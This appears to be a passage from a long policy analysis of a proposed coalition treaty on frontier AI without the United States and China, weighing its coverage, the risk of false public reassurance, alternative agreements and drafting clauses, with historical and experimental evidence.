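| Companies cancel the prohibited work | 4 | 90 | 4.3% | 94 |
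| Companies move it to non-members | 4 | 96 | 4% | 100 |
| Companies move it, and training outside the coalition then doubles | 4 | 192 | 2% | 196 |

Inspectors in the member countries would see full compliance and 60% less training in each of the last three cases, but the treaty reduces training worldwide in only one of them. A government that reported the 60% fall to its voters would mislead them, even though the figure is accurate.

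These figures apply to a treaty that limits training on members' territory. A treaty that limits which models companies may sell could reach much further, because most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States. So a voter who heard that a treaty covered "frontier AI" would need to know whether it regulated training or sales.

### Would people overrate it?

Experiments on climate agreements give some idea of what voters notice. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of imaginary agreements and asked which they preferred. They randomly varied the number of members (20, 80 or 160) and the members' share of world emissions (40%, 60% or 80%). People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement if it had 80 members instead of 20,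 and 15 points more likely if it had 160. A larger share of emissions also raised support, but by less.

The comparison is uneven, since 160 members is eight times as many as 20, while 80% of emissions is only twice 40%, so it doesn't establish that people judge an agreement by its number of members instead of its share of emissions. The people who most favoured climate cooperation were also much more sensitive to the share of emissions, and they are the ones most likely to campaign for something stronger. None of the imaginary agreements covered as little as 10% of the problem. Many people might recognise that an AI treaty with that little coverage was inadequate, if they knew the figure.

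People are unlikely to know this already. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in June and found that three times as many thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. The belief that China leads is hard to reconcile with where the hardware is. But it would not make a coalition treaty look better, because someone who thinks China leads can see that China has not joined.

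Politicians have already oversold an AI agreement. When 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, presented it as the start of an effort to "build public trust in AI by making sure it's safe". The declaration contained no specific rules, and The Next Web (2023) quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester who expected it to have no real effect on regulation. Because the United States and China both signed it, the declaration looked weightier than a treaty without them would.

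There is little sign that Bletchley or the summits after it satisfied the public, at least in the United States. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A month later, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, RAND) found very strong support among 2,000 adults for oversight of the most powerful systems. These polls show that the American public does not think enough has been done. They cannot show whether people would have been even more worried without the summits, which many Americans had probably never heard of.

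### What happened after the 1963 test ban

Arms control scholars call false reassurance the "lulling" effect. The best-known case is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) describes how quickly Americans lost interest in the danger of nuclear weapons. For a decade they had worried about fallout, which had turned up in wheat and milk, and thousands had marched against testing. In 1959, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring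 of 1964, and it disbanded.

Meanwhile, the arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though it had suspended testing for nearly three of those earlier years. Some of the later tests were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Testing had not faded as public concern had. One physicist whom Boyer quotes called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

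Boyer thinks the treaties of the period contributed to the apathy by giving an appearance of progress, but he offers several other explanations. Relations with Moscow had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, so nuclear war may really have become less likely. Officials were promoting nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical advances, and the theory of deterrence gave people reason to think the weapons would never be used. The Vietnam War then became the main concern of the press and the peace movement. In a 1969 poll, 63% of Americans named Vietnam among the country's most important problems and only 2% named nuclear war.

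Vietnam cannot explain the first part of the decline, because the student group collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. The end of the Cuban crisis and the treaty fit the timing better. In January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was already blaming both, along with vague signs of a thaw, for the public's loss of interest. These causes arrived within a year of each other, and the thaw helped to make the treaty possible, so nobody can now work out how much of the apathy each one produced.

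Being satisfied with a treaty is also different from being lulled by it. Many Americans had opposed testing because it was contaminating their food, and they got what they had marched for when the treaty largely ended American and Soviet fallout. They were mistaken only if they thought it had also slowed the arms race.

The Partial Test Ban could reassure people because the two main rivals had signed it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would probably reassure them less. But Boyer's point about visibility still applies quite well. Once nuclear tests moved underground, television had nothing to show and the danger came to seem unreal. A coalition treaty might similarly reduce the AI problems that people in its member countries meet in daily life, such as faulty products or unreported accidents, while the most dangerous development continued out of their sight in American and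 Chinese data centres.

The apathy lasted a long time but eventually ended. Wittner (2003) reports in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* that the movement was dormant by the early 1970s and began to revive in 1975. For supporters of a coalition treaty who think superintelligence is close, a decade of apathy would be too long.

Treaties can make governments feel too safe as well, though this complaint has usually come from people who wanted more weapons. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that the United States cut its arsenal under arms control treaties and often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept building and sometimes cheated. This doesn't fit the 1960s well, when the United States was testing heavily and developing missiles with several warheads. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*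 describes the opposite habit among Cold War politicians and the public, who dramatised military threats and played down what treaties had achieved.

In the 1980s Sean Lynn-Jones studied lulling for a Harvard project on American and Soviet arms control. He also studied the opposite, a "stimulating" effect in which an agreement leads a government to arm more. The Partial Test Ban is an example of both. It could calm the public, but President Kennedy won over the American military chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which could spur on the weapons laboratories.

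### When a small measure replaces a large one

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. Several climate researchers have tested whether a small measure makes people less willing to support a large one, an effect they call crowding out.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes how Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, used the campaign to survey about 12,000 people. The half who first ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken at home were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. A checklist with only one very easy action made no difference, perhaps because it didn't make people feel they had done enough. Werfel warned against applying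 the result to committed environmentalists.

A later set of six American experiments is closer to the choice between a weak treaty and a strong one, because it compared two government policies. One was a carbon tax. The other was a "nudge", a rule that households would get renewable electricity unless they opted out. The tax would cut emissions far more, but people in the first experiment rated the two as about equally effective. Some people could support only the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later versions the researchers changed the order of the questions instead:

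| Participants | What the second group also considered | Tax support without it | Tax support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | The electricity nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 401 adults | The electricity nudge | 45% | 26% |
| 401 adults | A nudge to save for retirement | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | The electricity nudge, asked about first | 76% | 59% |
| 379 adults | The electricity nudge, asked about first | 70% | 60% |

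The retirement nudge had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to support two policies at once. They seem to have treated the electricity nudge as a substitute for the tax. The result for the policy graduates matters most for a treaty, because they made this mistake despite their training, and more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

Support for the tax was higher when people knew how little the nudge would do. In the last experiment, another group learned before answering that the electricity nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Their support for the tax was 72%, against 60% for those who had considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed, which suggests that people who knew its effect was small could still favour both measures.

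Other researchers have also found crowding out, but not consistently. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports an experiment in New Zealand with owners of small rural properties (1,846 of them, according to Landcare Research). Those who first read about saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of national climate policy for agriculture. But *Moderating spillover* finds that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) advises presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

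Crowding out is therefore a real risk, but not one we can reliably predict. It is also easier to detect in the experiments than it would be in politics, because every participant hears about the small measure and answers questions minutes later. The largest drop in the table is 19 points. If 40% of a country's people heard about an AI treaty and all of them reacted that strongly, support for tougher rules would fall by less than 8 points. Support for AI rules aimed at companies might also fall less than support for a carbon tax, since voters would not expect to pay for the rules directly.

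### Could a treaty raise the alarm instead?

The opposite effect is also plausible. A treaty might show people that dozens of governments take a danger seriously, give campaigners a text to quote, and make costly rules at home seem fairer because other countries have accepted them too.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) tested part of this in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, with 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Support for a carbon tax rose from 53% when their own country would introduce it alone to 59% when other major economies would introduce one too. International action therefore increased support for a costly measure at home, whereas we would expect support to fall if such action lulled people into feeling safe.

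But the effect almost vanished among people who read that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change. In the nudge experiments, candid information stopped a weak measure from displacing a strong one, whereas here candid information about the tax's weakness removed the boost from acting together. This is awkward for supporters of a coalition treaty, because honestly describing a treaty that covers little frontier training might both prevent false reassurance and dampen enthusiasm for the treaty.

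The other major economies in that experiment were also joining, whereas a coalition treaty would be missing the two that matter most for AI. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* offers some support for starting smaller. In its computer simulations, attempts to go straight to a global agreement failed, while binding agreements within smaller groups gradually spread to the rest. Cooperation spread best when effort shifted to a global agreement once enough members were cooperating. The model assumes any group could start the process, but in AI, two countries do most of the frontier work, and cooperation among all the others might never reach them.

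Surveys about AI itself have not settled this question. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents favored proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 points, but favored international rules over national ones by only about 3. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

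A coalition treaty would thus be most popular in the countries that might join it. In the survey, people who saw AI as riskier also cared more about safety, which fits the idea that a treaty could weaken demand for strong rules if it made AI seem less risky. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary which countries took part or ask what people would want after a treaty was signed. In two American experiments, mikko, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried to increase support for international cooperation on AI by making people think about who could be trusted with superintelligence, or about a military crisis with China. Neither experiment found a significant effect, but with 39 and 40 participants they could have detected only a very large one, and support was already high.

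Boyer's history suggests that the campaign for a treaty may alarm the public before the treaty itself reassures them. The campaign for a test ban raised public concern about testing, and by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend the temporary halt then in force. Concern declined after the treaty was signed. A coalition treaty might follow the same pattern, though its campaigners would still have the United States and China to persuade after the signing. A coercive treaty would hardly reassure people at any stage, since its sanctions would keep the danger in the news. A members-only treaty could become routine much sooner.

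The effect also depends on whose worry declines. American voters could directly influence American policy, but they are less likely than people in member countries to hear about a treaty their government has rejected, and have less reason to feel protected by it. Voters in Canada or Japan are more likely to be reassured, but they have less influence over American laboratories. Their governments could still neglect work within their own power, such as requiring developers to evaluate models or preparing for AI accidents. A few officials could cause this harm without any change in public opinion by citing the treaty as a reason to postpone a domestic law.

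## Are the alternatives better, and can drafting reduce the harm?

Whether a coalition treaty would harm AI governance depends partly on what governments would have without it. At the end of 2026, the realistic alternatives are a deal between the United States and China, a political text that Britain wants the G20 to adopt, a Council of Europe convention that negotiators shaped to suit the United States, and no new agreement. Governments could also draft the treaty to do less harm, but some of the clauses that would make it safer would also make it weaker.

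### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced talks on AI guardrails in May 2026, the month Trump and Xi met in Beijing. There were still no guardrails four months later, when the two leaders' next summit began in Washington. That day, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position he said China shared.

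The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government can alert the other to serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and announced that both sides had adopted the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions, and the Chinese State Council's calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two governments would have to tell each other.

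CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

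The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he said instead that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

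China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention this understanding in its account of the meeting (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). It reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump proposed cooperating on "super intelligence". Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). By contrast, both governments' summaries included a similar promise from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

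American diplomats in Geneva argued that same week for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons instead of a binding treaty. This did not contradict Bessent, because the Shenzhen understanding is also voluntary.

So far, the two powers have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not limited what either may build. Middle powers gain little from this directly, because they have no seat in the dialogue and neither government has promised to pass on warnings to countries such as Canada or Brazil. A members-only treaty could even help here, since its parties would have to define an AI incident, which Washington and Beijing have yet to do.

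A members-only coalition treaty probably would not put the dialogue between the United States and China at risk. The two governments kept talking through a week in which the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips and the head of Nvidia resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An incident channel serves both governments, and neither would gain much by closing it in response to an agreement on testing rules between, say, Japan and Brazil.

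The more valuable thing at risk is a future US–China agreement that limits AI. It would cover about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing, against 10% at most for a coalition of everyone else. Suppose a limit's value is proportional to the computing it covers. A coalition treaty covering the full 10% would then do net harm only if it cut the chance of an equally strict US–China limit by more than 11 percentage points (10 divided by 90). If that chance were below 11% to begin with, the treaty could not do net harm in this way even if it eliminated the chance. A real coalition's share of frontier training might be closer to 2%, in which case a fall of just over two points would cancel the benefit.

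Many campaigners for a treaty should reject this calculation, because they think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal. If they are right, a limit that covers 10% of computing would do almost no good by itself, and nearly all the treaty's benefit or harm would come from its effect on the United States and China. These campaigners therefore have more reason than anyone else to worry about provoking the two countries.

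### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he has presented Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four elements:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
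- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third elements could be turned into duties that an inspector could check, but the first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those standards may show whether the Compact will contain anything more precise.

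Burnham has not announced what legal form the Compact would take. The G20 cannot make law and normally issues political declarations that every member accepts, so the Compact would almost certainly be non-binding. Any member could block it, and the United States has already asked the others not to create new AI oversight bodies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi still disagreed widely on international oversight of AI.

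Washington might sign anyway. In his account of Shenzhen, Bessent already accepted human control in principle, at least for military AI, and the voluntary accord that Trump and American companies signed in September includes outside audits. If Britain asks for no new institution or enforceable duty, the Compact would resemble the Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed because it constrained nobody. Such a Compact would be very unlikely to provoke either superpower, and would probably not slow either down.

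Britain's pursuit of a G20 text on AI may already be delaying regulation at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Critics fear that a coalition treaty would give officials a reason to wait, but in this case the reason is a non-binding text from a forum that includes both the United States and China. British governments had been putting off an AI bill since 2024, so this one might have waited anyway, but the promise of a future G20 text makes the delay easier to defend.

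### A treaty written to keep the United States in

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It invited the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and other non-members to help write its AI convention, which it adopted in May 2024. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each country decide how far to apply it to private companies. Several other governments were sympathetic, but the EU wanted the treaty to cover companies too.

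Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity, either by applying the convention's rules to that activity or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it must declare which method it has chosen. A government could argue that its existing laws count as appropriate measures.

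The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and defence is outside its scope. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model in a country that fully complied with the convention.

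The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the ten parties that signed the convention when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. After a year, no signatory had ratified it. The United States still has not, and its administration, which rejects international governance of AI, is unlikely to do so.

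So the negotiators weakened the duties on companies partly to win the support of a government that lost an election two months after signing. The weaker wording remains because every party would have to accept any amendment. This is a serious warning against weakening an AI treaty to attract a superpower. But a stronger text may not have been available even without the Americans, since Britain, Canada and Japan also wanted flexibility and might have refused to sign one.

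The flexible wording has one advantage for middle powers. A party may change its declaration at any time, so a group of middle powers could all declare that they will apply the convention's rules to private companies. Once the convention is in force, they would share binding duties without writing a new treaty, and Washington would find it hard to object to their use of an option its own negotiators sought. But they could not limit frontier training this way, because the convention exempts research.

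### Carrying on without a new agreement

Governments don't need a treaty to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind companies, and any country can pass a similar law, though few middle powers have. Regulators can also share methods informally. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which they could use to test models next year without ratifying a treaty.

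Having no agreement avoids most of the harms that critics attribute to a coalition treaty. But it does not protect a country from American pressure, as Canada found with its digital tax, and a country that regulates alone has less bargaining power. Like every existing alternative, it also sets no limits on AI training.

| Option | Whom it binds | To what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understandings of 2026 | Two governments, politically | Dialogue, incident warnings and, by the American account, human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, but without working details |
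| Manchester Compact | G20 members, almost certainly only politically | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, beneficial use | 2027, if no member blocks it |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with a choice of methods for private companies | About three months after five ratifications |
| No new agreement | Companies under national or EU law | Whatever each law requires | Now, where laws exist |
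| Members-only coalition treaty | Its parties | Duties such as incident reporting and model testing | Around the end of 2030 at the nuclear ban's pace |
| Coercive coalition treaty | Its parties, which also penalise outsiders | Limits on AI training, plus joint sanctions | Probably later, because of the 20% thresholds |

The date for the members-only treaty is based on talks opening in early 2027 and the treaty entering into force nearly four years later, as happened with the nuclear ban. A small group could bring its treaty into force sooner by requiring fewer ratifications. Even so, the options that could begin within a year are voluntary or national, and none of the binding international ones would limit training in the United States or China.

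Most of these options are compatible. Japan could support the Manchester Compact in 2027, ratify the Council of Europe convention and still join a coalition treaty later. The treaty would conflict with the other options only if it provoked someone, occupied the people who would have worked on them, or gave governments a reason to neglect them, and its drafters can influence all three.

### Clauses that answer the charges

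| Charge | Clause | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | A savings clause and a rule against lowering standards | Members using the treaty to escape or weaken other duties | Members that refuse to go beyond the treaty's minimum |
| Antagonism | Duties on members only, with no penalties for outsiders | Joint sanctions and most disputes under trade law | Anger at rules that cost American or Chinese companies money |
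| Lost attention | A duty to take proposals to inclusive forums and to yield to a stronger universal text | Members treating the treaty as a rival to those forums | The shortage of specialists |
| False reassurance | Published figures on how much AI the treaty covers | Misleading reports of high compliance | Officials who cite the treaty to delay a national law |

An AI treaty could avoid the complaint about the nuclear ban's Article 18 by including a savings clause, which would state that nothing in the treaty reduces a party's duties under existing agreements. The clause would take very little away from a members-only treaty, but it would greatly weaken a coercive one, whose export restrictions would have to give way to World Trade Organization rules unless a security exception covered them.

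**A rule against lowering standards** would stop a member from weakening its own AI laws and citing the treaty's lower minimum as an excuse. To avoid the gap in the nuclear ban's Article 3, an AI treaty should protect both the standards each member has when it joins and any improvements it makes afterwards. But making every improvement permanent might discourage governments from experimenting, so drafters would need to let members replace a bad rule with an equally protective one.

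Trade agreements show how such promises can fail. The United States accused Guatemala of breaching their free trade agreement by not enforcing its labour laws. In 2017 an arbitration panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce some of those laws, but it rejected the complaint because the agreement covered only failures that affected trade, and the United States had not proved that these did. An AI treaty should therefore not require a government to show commercial harm before it can complain.

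**No penalties for outsiders.** A treaty that applied the same rules to foreign and domestic companies would be harder to attack as discriminatory. It could also accept equivalent foreign rules, so that an American company that had already reported an incident under California's law could send the same report to Japan and Brazil, for example. The EU does something similar in privacy law, letting companies transfer personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. But its top court has twice struck down arrangements with the United States because American surveillance went too far. Accepting equivalent rules would lower foreign companies' compliance costs only as long as treaty members trusted those companies' home countries.

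This would not remove the risk of retaliation either, since Washington has threatened countries over taxes and regulations that applied only in their own markets. The treaty's drafters should also be wary of including a general power to add protocols, like the one in the nuclear ban treaty, because an American official could describe a mild AI treaty with that power as a first step toward a coercive one.

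**Inclusive forums.** The treaty could require members to present its definitions and testing methods at the UN Dialogue or the G20, which would let other states use work the coalition had already paid for. Members could also save on travel by holding their own meetings in Geneva in the same week as UN meetings, though neither step would create more specialists.

The duty to yield to a stronger universal text is more difficult, because people can disagree about which text is stronger. Suppose the United States and China agreed to a training cap that was ten times higher than the coalition's but covered at least nine times as much of the world's computing. The treaty could let its members decide by a two-thirds vote which text is stronger. It could also suspend their stricter limits instead of ending them, so that the limits would return if either superpower later withdrew.

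A clause of this kind would not have saved the cluster munitions protocol of 2011, because members of the cluster munitions ban saw that text as weaker than their own. To prevent a repeat, coalition members would have to promise not to block a weaker agreement in an inclusive forum, provided they could keep their own rules. But if a superpower knows that the coalition will accept anything, it has less reason to offer more than the minimum. Members might do better to limit the promise to agreements that bind both superpowers to something measurable, such as a cap or inspections.

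**Coverage figures.** Each year the treaty's secretariat could publish the members' share of the world's AI computing and frontier training, alongside the worldwide totals, to help show whether companies had moved the work elsewhere. Because the secretariat could not inspect data centres in the United States or China, it would have to rely on outside estimates for much of this, and it should publish the range of uncertainty.

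Candid figures would probably help people who read them, as they did in the American experiments on climate policy. But a minister who wants to postpone a national AI law can still do so after seeing the coverage figures. A deadline for every party to pass its own law would address such delays more directly. The Manchester Compact could include the same promise as a political commitment, starting with Britain.

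### What a treaty loses without penalties

The Conjecture and ControlAI plan depends on penalties for staying outside. If drafters remove them, they remove most of what provokes the superpowers, but also the coalition's intended means of winning them over. The coalition could still offer access to its members' markets to companies that follow the rules. This can change how American companies test and sell a model, but it gives the US government little reason to stop a training run in Texas.

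The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is good evidence that penalties on outsiders can work. Its parties agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. Richer countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after that fund had been promised.

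But the United States and the European Community, then the largest producers of the chemicals, belonged to the Montreal Protocol from the beginning and were threatening to withhold goods from countries with smaller industries. In the AI plan, the smaller producers would make the threats, with the partial exception of the European, Japanese and South Korean companies that supply chipmaking equipment and memory. American manufacturers had also started developing substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas a company that gives up superintelligence has no substitute to sell.

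How much the treaty loses by dropping penalties therefore depends on whether they would have worked. If the coalition would break apart under pressure, as Leicht expects, it loses almost nothing. If the superpowers would eventually yield, the members-only version is much less ambitious than a treaty with penalties. It could still be worth having for incident reports, common tests and safer products in member countries, but it should not be presented as a way to prevent superintelligence.

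A middle course would keep penalties for members that break the rules while offering outsiders benefits for joining, such as shared testing facilities or quicker approval for their companies' models. These benefits might attract Kenya or Chile, but they are tiny compared with what the United States and China think they could gain from leading in AI.

### Powerful states that joined late

Supporters can point out that powerful states sometimes join a treaty long after rejecting it. France and China both refused to sign the NPT in 1968. China condemned it as discriminatory, while France promised to behave as if it had signed. Both joined in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. A superpower that refused to join an AI treaty in 2027 could likewise change its mind and join later, if the treaty were still in force.

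The precedent gives much weaker support for starting without the leaders, because the United States and the Soviet Union, by far the largest nuclear powers, wrote the NPT together and belonged to it from the start. France and China were smaller nuclear powers that joined a treaty the leaders already supported. The equivalent in AI would be Britain or France joining an agreement between the United States and China, which is the order MIRI proposes.

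France and China also gave up very little by joining the NPT. As two of the five recognised nuclear powers, they kept their arsenals, and both went on testing until 1996. India, which would have had to disarm, has never joined. A coalition treaty that limited AI training would put the United States and China in a position closer to India's, because they would have to give up what sets them apart.

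The 1997 landmine ban is a closer match, since the United States, Russia and China all stayed out and, almost thirty years later, still haven't joined. American policy has moved towards the ban and away from it as presidents changed, and in 2024 the Biden administration began sending these mines to Ukraine after earlier restricting their use. For campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years, even the 22 years that France and China took would be far too long.
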